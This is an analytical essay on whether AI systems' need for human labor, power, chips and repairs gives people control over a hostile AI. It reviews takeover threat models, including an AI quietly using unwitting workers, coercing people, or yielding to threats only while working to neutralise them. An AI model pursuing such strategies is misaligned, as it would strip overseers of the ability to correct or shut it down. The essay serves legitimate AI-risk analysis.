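# Does an AI's Dependence on Human Labor Give Humans Control over It?

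## What running an AI system requires from people

An AI system such as a large language model is software, so it needs hardware to run, and people build, power, cool and repair that hardware. Some writers conclude that humans will therefore be able to control even a hostile AI. Critics answer that people may be unable or unwilling to withhold their labor, even if an AI needs it. Both sides start from the same physical facts about what work people still do for AI systems, how many people do it, and how long the machines would last if the work stopped.

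A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not people survive and whether or not the systems still need human help. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly hold firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

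### From the mine to the chip factory

Chips and the equipment around them require silicon, copper, gallium, germanium and rare earths, and people run the mines and refineries that supply these. China does 80 to 90 percent of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025). A single very large data center campus can hold nearly as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year. But Van de Graaf cites projections that data centers might use only 2 percent of the world's copper and silicon by 2030. Nearly all mined copper goes to other uses, so counting every copper miner would overstate how much mining labor AI requires. Data centers could account for a larger share of gallium demand, over a tenth.

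Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips that developers use to train leading models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them. TSMC employed 90,557 people at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians, according to its annual report. Automated systems already carry the silicon wafers around much of the factory floor. The remaining human work is largely developing each manufacturing process, raising its yield (the share of chips that work) and tracking down defects. Much of what engineers know about this work is unwritten and taught through apprenticeship, as the research group AI Impacts points out, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

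TSMC also buys many of its supplies from other companies, and lists five major suppliers each for raw wafers, chemicals, gases, lithographic materials and polishing supplies. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers, come mainly from the Dutch company ASML. According to its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML had more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and produced 535 machines that year.

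An AI data center also needs many chips besides Nvidia's processors. One server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips of all kinds, according to LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). The chip industry as a whole employs about 2.2 million people, based on the sum of regional headcounts on an undated map from the SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of the chip makers' trade association. The foundation expects the industry to need 2.6 million by 2030. In the United States, 368,400 people worked in semiconductor and electronic component manufacturing in March 2026, down from about 401,000 in 2023, according to federal data in AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). These totals include people who make chips for cars, phones and washing machines.

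### Building and staffing a data center

A data center building takes 18 to 36 months to build, and construction employs 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt of capacity at its peak, according to a workforce study cited by the consultancy Chmura. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus needs 700 to 2,000 workers at peak. Oracle (2025) reported more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day at the eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. DCD's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* cites a builders' association economist who describes surging demand for electricians who can do precision wiring. Electricians are already scarce, and about a fifth of those in the United States are over 55.

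Published figures for how many people work at a large data center after construction ends differ by more than a factor of ten. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, puts the number at typically more than a thousand per site. Quartz (2026) found that even optimistic projections for Abilene are in the low hundreds, and that the developer's contract requires only 57 permanent jobs. Meta expects to keep about 500 people at its Louisiana data center after roughly 5,000 have built it, and Microsoft plans on up to 600 at a campus in Indiana. Pitcock was arguing that data centers are good for local employment, and his number covers sites as they "grow, and evolve over time". A few hundred looks like the safer guess for a large campus today.

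Those few hundred people work in shifts around the clock. Technicians look after the servers, and facilities engineers maintain the electrical, mechanical and cooling systems and the backup generators. Logistics staff order and receive parts, and guards watch the site.

National counts are much larger but less specific. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives 501,000 American data center workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. A newer federal series, FRED's *All Employees, Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services* (2026), gives 466,100 for May 2026. Both probably cover much the same industry, including office staff at web hosting firms, so neither isolates the people who look after AI hardware. Before the AI building boom, the Uptime Institute (2020), which advises data center operators,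 forecast nearly 2.3 million data center staff worldwide in 2025, from designers to operators.

### Power, cooling and networks

Electricity employs far more people than any other link in the chain. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024. Of these, 22.6 million worked in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*, which reports on the same study. These workers supply all electricity users, and data centers use only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity.

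Far fewer people run power plants. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 161,100 workers in private electric power generation in December 2025, with nuclear sites having the most staff, an average of 192 jobs each. The Department of Energy's figure for power generation, 933,800 in 2024 according to Industrial Info, is nearly six times as large, mostly because the Bureau counts only establishments whose main business is producing electricity. Another 1,054,400 Americans worked in fuels. The Bureau's count is the better guide to how many plant workers are needed to keep electricity flowing in the short term, but it leaves out the grid crews and fuel suppliers who are also needed.

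AI has so far changed little of this work. It helps energy companies with permits, safety and training, but the IEA found that it does not significantly reduce the need for construction, operations and maintenance workers, whose jobs are mostly manual.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so data centers need mechanics and air-conditioning technicians to keep their cooling equipment running. Large data centers can draw millions of gallons of water a day for cooling. Power plants consume far more water generating electricity for data centers than the centers consume themselves.

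Long-distance fiber carries requests and answers between a data center and its users. Inside the data center, cables, network cards and optical transceivers (devices that turn electrical signals into light and back) join tens of thousands of processors into one machine. Much of the repair work begins in this internal network.

### How often the hardware breaks

Breakdowns are routine at this scale. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 links between network cards and switches, one for each GPU (the type of processor that does most AI computation). If each link lasts five years (about 43,800 hours) on average, the first failure comes after roughly 43,800 ÷ 100,000 hours, or 26 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives a similar estimate for GPU failures, about one every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

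*AIReSim* (2026) reports that Meta logged 466 failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models, about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. The processors in a training run work in lockstep, so a single fault can halt the whole job.

An AI would keep running for more than an hour without technicians. Training software saves its progress at intervals, so when a machine breaks, operators can replace it with a spare and restart, and much of that process can run automatically. Breakdowns disrupt serving a finished model to users even less, because many copies run on separate groups of machines. Engineers are also working on software that keeps running without waiting for a repair, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) describes one such system.

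A slower danger is the gradual failure of hardware. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's report of monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent in the company's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. In a simulation of large clusters, *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that a hardware failure takes three to five days to fix, and notes that this may be too low for parts in high demand. Operators therefore keep machines in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their jobs require.

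IBM's failure rates and Cui's reserves allow a rough estimate of how long a cluster could go without repairs. A cluster with a 5 percent reserve that loses 5 percent of its machines a month would use up the reserve in about one month. With a 20 percent reserve and losses of 2 percent a month, it would take about nine. After that the cluster would shrink, and half of all its machines would have failed between 14 and 34 months after the last repair. The calculation treats every failure as permanent and the rate as constant, but a reset or a swapped cable fixes some faults, and dust, heat and age would make neglected machines fail faster. The failure rate of one 16,000-GPU cluster varied sevenfold over time.

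### Keeping systems running and making more of them

Keeping existing AI systems running takes power plant operators, line workers, fuel suppliers, data center staff and makers of spare parts. Building more systems takes different people: miners, chip engineers, lithography specialists and construction crews. If all the chip engineers and construction crews stopped working, existing systems would keep running.

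The distinction between upkeep and expansion fades with time. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, after which even upkeep requires a chip factory. Expansion does not always require new hardware. Cotra notes that AI systems could at first add copies of themselves by distilling their abilities into smaller models or making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects these gains to run out eventually.

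The table below orders the inputs by how soon losing them would impair the system. Its rough estimates are based on general engineering knowledge, and the actual times vary widely between sites.

| Input that stops | When an AI system would suffer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with no backup | Within seconds | Chips cannot compute without current |
| Cooling | Within minutes | Rough estimate; chips slow down or shut off as they overheat |
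| Grid electricity, with backup generators | Hours to days, until the generators' fuel runs out | Rough estimate |
| Fuel for power plants | Days to months, depending on the plant and its stocks | Rough estimate |
| Repairs and spare parts | Days with no spares; about one to nine months with a reserve of 5 to 20 percent | Calculated from IBM's failure rates in *ReviveMoE* and reserves in Cui |
| New chips | Expansion slows as stocks run out; existing GPUs wear out in about five to seven years | AI Impacts |
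| New data center buildings | Running systems lose nothing; expansion stops once current projects, at 18 to 36 months per building, are finished | Chmura |
| Mined materials | Years, as shortages work through to chips and spare parts | Rough estimate |

The times count from when an input stops, which can be later than when people stop working. A power plant, for example, keeps running for some time after its operators leave, and how long depends on the plant.

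### Self-sufficient AI

An AI system that could do all of this work through machines would not need people. Cotra calls this a *self-sufficient* AI population, meaning a set of AI systems together with their physical infrastructure, including the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. A population is self-sufficient if, were all humans suddenly to die, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", which requires expansion as well as upkeep. Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have built and handed over, so an AI clever enough to run the grid through robots would not be self-sufficient if humans ran the grid and the robots did not exist.

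No current AI system is self-sufficient. Cotra wrote in January that AI systems "clearly don't possess" the necessary capabilities, though she thought a self-sufficient population of them was more likely than not within ten years. In August 2026, Burleigh reported in *America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030* that humanoid robots were not yet doing a sizable amount of the country's blue-collar work. Goldman Sachs estimated the 2025 world market for these robots at 20,000 units, fewer than one for every thousand people who work in electricity.

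## The argument that dependence makes an AI controllable

Some writers find it reassuring that no AI system can yet keep itself running. They argue that an AI that relies on people for electricity, repairs and chips could not destroy those people without endangering itself, and would struggle to rule them. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, and Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, each made a version of this argument in the spring of 2023. Heninger argued only that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Lee went further and expected people to have decades to prevent a takeover.

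### Why a smarter AI might still lack power

Lee wrote *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* for Understanding AI about a week after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had remarked that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Lee accepted that AI systems might come to outthink people and even improve their own code very quickly. But he doubted that this would give them power, because taking over the world also requires workers, infrastructure and raw materials, and a rogue AI would start out controlling none of them.

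He compares such an AI to Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use the bomb. An AI that invented a superweapon would also need people to build it, and they might keep it for themselves.

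Lee also imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. The expert would starve or be killed by Neanderthals long before making a gun. Lee thinks people have power over nature because large societies contain thousands of kinds of specialist, each using tools that other specialists make, and that intelligence cut off from such a society achieves little.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might wipe out humanity with an engineered virus. Under the heading "AI needs us more than we need it", Lee grants for the sake of argument that the virus would work, but replies that the AI "would still need some humans around to keep its data centers running". If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI that relied on it. Few if any robots could mend an overhead power line or replace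 a failing server, and robots themselves need people to repair them.

He thought a takeover would become more plausible once robots did a large share of physical work, which might happen in a few decades. He concluded that any takeover would be gradual and that people would have "plenty of time to change course".

When readers challenged this argument in the comments at Understanding AI, Lee replied with the example of an AI that has a trillion dollars and the mental labor of a million workers, and tries to build an army of robots. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled recruits would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could produce plenty of small arms, but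 a world war also requires heavy equipment. Lee also doubts that an AI could inspire enough loyalty in human accomplices to keep a long plot secret.

Other writers have supported parts of this case. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. In the book's central story, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI, which Kraus finds seriously implausible. He expects visible disruptions, such as job losses and bioterrorism, before superhuman AI arrives, and these could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Noah Smith, an economics blogger, has become much more worried about AI since 2023, but he still writes in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion) that AI will need people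 as its agents in the physical world "for years to come".

Nearly all of the obstacles Lee describes apply to an AI that has to build something new. A robot army, for example, needs a site, permits and recruits. An AI that already runs in a commercial data center has a site, a trained staff and regular deliveries of parts, and its operator pays the bills. Unlike Szilard and the time traveler, it doesn't have to find helpers. Lee therefore gives good reasons to think that a hostile AI could not quickly do without people, but these reasons don't show that people would stop working for it.

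Lee wants people to preserve AI's dependence on them, and he does not claim that it protects them automatically. He advises keeping the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, keeping human operators in charge of military drones, and thinking hard before putting large numbers of robots and self-driving cars into service. He takes some comfort from past cyberattacks, such as one in 2015 that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee thinks that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times as common and ten times as damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human survival. But this assumes that people keep firm control of physical assets, and he conceded to one reader that "we collectively" might lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

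### Why killing everyone might be suicide

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, which Heninger wrote for AI Impacts, responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone alive dying at once. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would be left with a failing power grid and no workers in the chip industry.

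Heninger accepts that the AI might be able to teach itself the work, but says it could not be confident of this without trying. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still could not run a chip factory. An AI that killed humans before learning the work would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

The size of that gamble depends on how soon the AI would need each skill. Fuel for power plants might last days to months, so the AI would have to learn to run a grid almost at once. It could take longer to learn to make chips, because if it had robots to do simple repairs, it could keep many of its existing GPUs running for years. It would only need good reason to expect a working chip factory before too many of them failed. A commenter on Heninger's post suggested that an AI with enough automated industry might have years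 to learn how to repair and expand it.

The AI might instead practice everything before it killed anyone. Heninger answers that people would notice. An AI that is making chips or maintaining its own power supply is much easier to detect than one that is lying about its goals. And if people thought of asking an AI to prove it could rebuild itself from scratch, they would recognize the request as dangerous.

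This answer looks weaker than it did in 2023, because people may want the AI to practice doing their work. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she expects AI companies, chip factories and makers of chipmaking equipment to race to automate their own work as soon as AI systems can do it. If they do, everyone could watch an AI learn to run a chip factory and consider it only a good investment.

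Heninger also considers an AI that enslaves workers with the relevant skills, or persuades them to cooperate, until it has learned those skills itself. He says this could work if the AI got all of the relevant people to cooperate. He thinks that would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the people in the supply chain are spread around the world and may have little in common politically.

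Heninger treats workers' cooperation as something an AI would have to win. He is probably right about an AI that has shown itself to be an enemy and has to hold on to every worker. But an AI that nobody suspects doesn't need to persuade anyone. The crews who maintain the power lines to a data center already come to work because a utility pays them, and they would keep coming unless somebody acted to stop them.

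Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger limits his argument to AI systems with long-term goals, which they can pursue only if they continue to exist. He says a system without such goals would have less reason to gather resources or kill anyone, though he accepts that murder-suicide remains possible. His argument also assumes an AI competent enough to understand its own needs. Another reader of the post imagined a cruder system that seizes computers and power supplies, does enormous harm, and discovers only when it needs maintenance that nobody is left to provide it. Dependence also would not deter a person who used AI to kill. Smith most fears a terrorist who gets an AI to design a hundred viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them.

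### Three conclusions and what they require

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that AI will not soon kill everyone, that AI cannot take over, and that humans can control even a hostile AI. The third claim is the most ambitious, since control means being able to correct the AI, redirect it or shut it down. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, moves from the first claim to something close to the third in a few lines. It argues that AI systems need people, while people "can exist just fine without AIs", so a rational AI would recognize this "power imbalance" and cooperate.

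The table lists the seven premises of the argument from the need for human labor to human control. "Yes" means the conclusion at the top of the column depends on the premise.

| Premise | AI will not soon kill everyone | AI cannot take over | Humans can control a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems need physical inputs that only human labor supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. They will go on needing that labor for years, because robots and automated industry spread slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
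| 3. A hostile AI wants to keep running and understands what it needs | Yes | No | Only if people rely on threats |
| 4. People find out that the AI is hostile and know which work keeps it running | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Those people want to stop doing that work | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Enough of them can stop at the same time to halt or cripple the AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. People who can halt the AI can also change what it does | No | No | Yes, except for a permanent shutdown |

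The table covers only protection that comes from dependence. Other things could also stop a takeover, such as good security at AI companies or, as Kraus suggests, other AI systems that side with humans.

The conclusion that dependence gives an AI a reason not to cause human extinction requires the fewest assumptions, because killing everyone would end the labor it depends on. An AI that understood its own needs would have this reason even if people did not know what their work supported and had never agreed or organized to stop.

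Michael Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) gives this conclusion some independent support. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that this would be very hard, though not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to keep hunting survivors after society had started to collapse. Vermeer's team therefore lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction, along with the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions.

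Even so, an AI's need for workers gives it a reason to spare only those workers and the people who grow their food and treat their illnesses. One of Heninger's readers imagined an AI that uses implants to control a fraction of today's population and has them do all the work that matters for computing. The reader also suggested that the cheapest and fastest way for an AI to become self-sufficient might involve keeping some humans around for generations.

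Vermeer's team counted only complete extinction, so their result is little evidence about whether an AI could take power. Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply to the study, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so the AI could carry out its plans whenever it liked.

Cotra writes that AI systems might keep robust control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. She agrees with Heninger that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". But because a takeover can leave people alive and working, she does not see a lack of self-sufficiency as a reason to delay safety measures. She adds that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building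 what they lack, perhaps in secret.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post from the same circle of online forums, makes a similar distinction. An AI would need robots that can run everything to rule a world without people, but it could do without them if it enslaved people instead. The post also contains one of the better arguments on the optimists' side. An AI that still depends on a few data centers is exposed to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts, and unlike people, it cannot survive without electricity. This is a weakness only if the AI's opponents have identified it and decided to attack.

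Even if people halted a hostile AI by refusing to work, it would be as hostile as before when they turned it back on, unless someone changed it. A power plant operator can cut off a data center's electricity but cannot retrain the model that runs there. Retraining takes developers who have access to the model and know how to fix it. People could instead leave the AI off for good, but they would lose everything useful it did.

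People have leverage over an AI if they can change what it does by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. Such threats might work without any retraining, because an AI that wants to keep running might give in. It might also give in only temporarily, while working to make the next threat ineffective. A reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* compared this to Uber, which tried to develop driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make money. The reader noted that the drivers kept driving for Uber in the meantime.

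### The steps that critics dispute

Critics of the argument mostly accept that AI systems need human labor today. They object to the step from need to control, which takes for granted that the people who do the work will act as one. That requires three conditions:

- People know that their work supports a hostile AI.
- They want to stop.
- Enough of them can stop together to make a difference.

The Ukrainian utility crews who restored the power in 2015 could see the blackout, wanted the lights back on, and worked for companies that could send them where they needed to go. One of Lee's readers described a case with none of these advantages. A rogue AI that got into the computers of an Amazon warehouse could ship anything anywhere, because the staff follow the computers' instructions when they pick and pack. They would not know that anything was wrong, so they would not think to refuse. Lee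 replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone could get from there to taking over the world. That is a reasonable doubt about the plot as a whole, but it does not answer the reader's point that an AI could get human help without a loyal accomplice.

A reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* made the same objection using the example of farm animals. The post compares AI's need for people to people's need for plants and animals, which people raise in abundance. The reader replied that this dependence has turned most of the world's animals into livestock, which "isn't exactly 'good end'". Cattle have no say in how a farm is run, even though the farmer could not stay in business without them.

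The optimists are counting on people's ability to do things that cattle cannot, such as read the news, talk to one another and go on strike. Another of Lee's readers predicted that political enemies would unite against an AI plot as soon as anyone suspected one. Lee agreed that a shared enemy is a powerful force. Three years later, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI gives people orders through earpieces. Lee said he did not think people would put up with that, and he hoped they would not.

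## Dependence and leverage defined

An AI system has *material dependence* on people if it needs physical inputs, such as power, chips and repairs, that only human work now supplies. This dependence gives people leverage only if they can credibly threaten to withhold those inputs. A theory of power from sociology helps explain why.

### Emerson's theory of power

The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), argued that power is "a property of the social relation". To say that someone is powerful means little until one adds over whom. He connected power to dependence with a short equation:

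P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The power of A over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with B's stake in what A supplies and falls as it becomes easier for B to switch to another source of the same thing. Emerson specified only these directions and left experiments to determine how the two factors combine, so nobody can calculate an amount of power from the equation. He defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B, which becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to do.

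A second equation sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. *The AI apocalypse myth* in effect sets this power to zero when it claims that people can exist just fine without AI. If people come to rely on an AI for their income or medical care, the AI or its owner has power over them too. The two powers do not cancel out, and Emerson thought that two parties who depend heavily on each other can each have a great deal of control over the other.

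B's alternatives often matter more than its stake. Emerson asked whether baseball teams value a pitcher above a center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he asked the same about physicists and plumbers. He suspected the reason was scarcity. A worker's power over an AI therefore depends on how easily the worker can be replaced, as well as on how long the AI could last without the work. Chips overheat within minutes if cooling stops, but a cooling mechanic has very little power if the operator can find a replacement by the next morning.

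Emerson illustrated the theory with children. Two children who are each other's only playmates will probably take turns and treat each other as equals. Then a third child moves in and gets to know only the first. The first child enjoys playing with the second as much as before but now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that the first would slowly come to dominate the second, even if none of them understood why.

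He listed four ways to restore the balance in such a relationship:

- The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies.
- The weaker party can find another source.
- The weaker party can make the stronger one value the relationship more, for example by giving it status.
- The weaker party can deprive the stronger one of its alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with them.

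If the second and third children agreed to play only as a pair, the first would have to accept both or play alone. Emerson called such a pair a "collective actor" and gave the organization of labor as a historical example.

An AI that depended on its technicians could use the first two methods by running on hardware that needs fewer repairs or by getting robots to do the repairs. The argument that people could control an AI by refusing to work relies on the fourth method, which people have to carry out.

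### Why humanity is not one actor

Emerson's actors can be people or groups, so his theory allows humanity to be A and an AI to be B. But a group counts as one actor only when its members act together, and no organization can grant or refuse the world's labor on humanity's behalf. The operator of a data center deals with separate employees, contractors and suppliers, and it can replace most of them individually. It may therefore depend very little on any one of them, even though it depends completely on all of them together.

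The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), distinguished two sources of workers' power. *Structural power* comes simply from where workers are located in the economy. Wright's examples are workers in a tight labor market and a group of workers with a strategic position in a key industry. *Associational power* comes from forming collective organizations, such as unions, political parties and works councils.

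An electrician who can do precision wiring has some structural power today because data center builders cannot easily find another. A security guard at the same site probably has almost none, but could gain associational power by joining a union that also represents the electricians. Wright notes that structural power can influence associational power, but workers can have one without the other. AI systems' need for human labor implies that some workers in the supply chain have structural power, but it doesn't determine which ones, and it gives none of them associational power.

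### Crops and drivers

Emerson was describing relationships in which each party can, to some degree, grant or deny what the other wants. His theory therefore does not cover a farmer's dependence on a wheat crop. The farmer has an enormous stake in the crop and, once the planting season has passed, few alternatives, so applying Emerson's equation mechanically would give the wheat great power over the farmer. The wheat has no such power because it cannot make a demand and withhold its grain until the farmer meets it. A supplier needs some choice about whether to supply to gain power from another party's dependence.

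The farmer waters the wheat and kills its pests for the sake of the harvest, and then cuts the wheat down. *The AI apocalypse myth* presents this kind of care as reassuring, but such care can also end when the need behind it ends. One reader of the post pointed out that the horse population fell massively once cars did the same work better and more cheaply.

Technicians, unlike wheat, can make demands. But if they don't know they are supporting a hostile AI, they have no reason to make any, so the AI can depend on their work as much as on a crop.

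Uber's drivers know whom they work for, and many are unhappy with the terms. The company's ride business was built on human drivers, and Uber (2025) told investors it had 9.4 million drivers and couriers. If they all stopped on the same day, most of its business would stop too, but when one driver logs off, another takes the next fare.

Uber no longer develops its own driverless cars, but it now offers rides in other companies' vehicles. It has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, according to Singh's *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that it expected to commit over $10 billion to driverless vehicles in the coming years. Driverless rides were then available through Uber in seven cities, with as many as 15 planned by the end of the year, Yildirim reported in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (2026). In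 December, fully driverless cars from Motional, a company owned by Hyundai, began serving Uber customers in Las Vegas, according to Broderick's *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026). Much of Uber's revenue still comes from rides with human drivers, so their work is helping to pay for the vehicles that will replace them.

Benjamin Fong, in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (2026), describes gig work as part of a broader shift toward individual bargaining. American drivers are legally independent contractors, so they lack the federal protections for organizing that employees have. Their pay suggests they have had little leverage. A California drivers' group, which has an interest in a low figure, estimates that drivers take home an average of about $6.20 an hour. A company that sells data to gig workers puts the median at $21.92, but that figure counts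 only time spent driving and doesn't subtract fuel, maintenance or wear on the car.

Some drivers have recently begun to bargain together. British Columbia changed its law in 2023 to treat platform workers as employees, and 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized. In April 2026 they won what Fong calls the first contract of its kind in North America. Massachusetts, California and Illinois have passed laws that let drivers unionize without becoming employees. California's labor board has recognized a drivers' union, according to Leathley's *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026). Thousands of Massachusetts drivers rallied in November while their union negotiated a first contract, CBS News reported in *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*.

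The drivers in Victoria did the same work before and after they unionized, but afterward Uber had to negotiate with them as one party. In Emerson's terms, Uber is cultivating alternatives to its drivers, while the drivers are forming a coalition to limit those alternatives. The order matters because a union that forms after driverless cars have taken over most trips will have little labor to withhold.

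### An AI that needs 60 of 100 technicians

The size of a need is different from the leverage it creates. Suppose an AI system runs in one data center with 100 equally skilled technicians. It runs normally when any 60 of them are at work and stops when there are fewer. It has no spare machines, and nobody outside the group can do the job. The AI's need for technicians is about as great as it could be.

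The AI needs 60 of its 100 technicians, so it would keep running if 40 resigned. Its *blocking group*, the smallest number of people whose joint refusal would stop the system, is therefore 41. A technician who refused alone would lose a salary without stopping the system. The size of the blocking group doesn't measure how likely 41 people are to refuse together.

Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can gain by acting together, has two standard ways to estimate how much the technicians could get. Let the value of keeping the AI running for a year equal 1. The AI and the technicians can divide this value in any way they agree on, as money or as concessions about what the AI does. A technician's share is what he or she gets beyond the ordinary wage that makes the job worth taking.

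The *core* is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by breaking away and working on its own. The AI and any 60 technicians can produce the full value without the other 40. If those 40 were getting anything beyond their ordinary wages, the AI and the 60 could drop them and split the savings. The technicians are interchangeable, so any of them could be among the 40 dropped. The core therefore contains only one division, in which the AI keeps the full value and the technicians get only their ordinary wages.

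To calculate the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, imagine that the 101 players (the AI and its 100 technicians) enter a room one at a time, and that each receives the value added by their arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of what they receive over every possible order of arrival.

The AI adds the full value if at least 60 technicians are already in the room when it arrives, and nothing otherwise. The number already there is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and 41 of those 101 possibilities are 60 or more. The AI's Shapley value is therefore 41/101 of the full value, or about 41 percent. The technicians share the remaining 60/101, about 0.6 percent each.

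When the technicians bargain singly, they get nothing under the core and 59 percent under the Shapley value. The core reflects competition, because the AI has 100 technicians to choose from and anyone who asks for more is competing with people who would accept less. The Shapley value reflects average contributions. It credits a technician for every order of arrival in which he or she is the sixtieth technician and the AI is already there. In a data center with 40 technicians to spare, the AI never has to wait for a particular technician to arrive.

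Now suppose that all 100 technicians join a union that bargains for them as one body. Neither the AI nor the union can produce any value without the other. Whichever joins second adds all the value, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The core now contains every possible division, from the AI keeping everything to the union keeping everything, because neither side can do better alone. The core therefore does not determine which division they will agree on.

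If the AI needed all 100 technicians, each would have a veto even without a union. Any division would again be in the core, and a single technician could in principle hold out for most of the value. The Shapley value would be 1/101 for the AI and for each technician, because only the last player to arrive would add anything.

The table compares these cases with two smaller unions.

| Situation | Technicians' total share in the core | Technicians' total Shapley value |
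|---|---|---|
| Any 60 needed, no union | Nothing | 59 percent |
| Any 60 needed, 40 in a union | Nothing | 56 percent |
| Any 60 needed, 41 in a union | Anything from nothing to everything, all of it going to union members | 55 percent |
| Any 60 needed, all 100 in a union | Anything from nothing to everything | 50 percent |
| All 100 needed, no union | Anything from nothing to everything | 99 percent |

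In the core, a union of 40 technicians gets nothing, because the AI can run with the 60 nonmembers. Once one more technician joins, the union can stop the system, so it can bargain for any share. Under the Shapley value, the union's share rises only from 43 to 45 percent.

The Shapley values in the table fall as the union grows because the calculation treats a union as a single arrival. A hundred separate technicians have many chances to be the one who completes the group, while a union has only one. The fall is not by itself a reason for technicians to avoid unions, because the calculation leaves out their main use to workers, which is to stop members from competing with each other. For interchangeable people who have not organized, the core is the better guide.

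One weakness of the core is that it assumes the AI can switch between technicians instantly and at no cost. In practice, negotiating with replacements takes time, and a union of 40 could cause trouble if a few nonmembers fell ill. The core also doesn't determine the result once a strike is possible, which would then depend largely on who could hold out longer. The reserves of spare machines described earlier might keep a real cluster at full capacity for one to nine months without repairs, which is longer than many technicians could go without pay.

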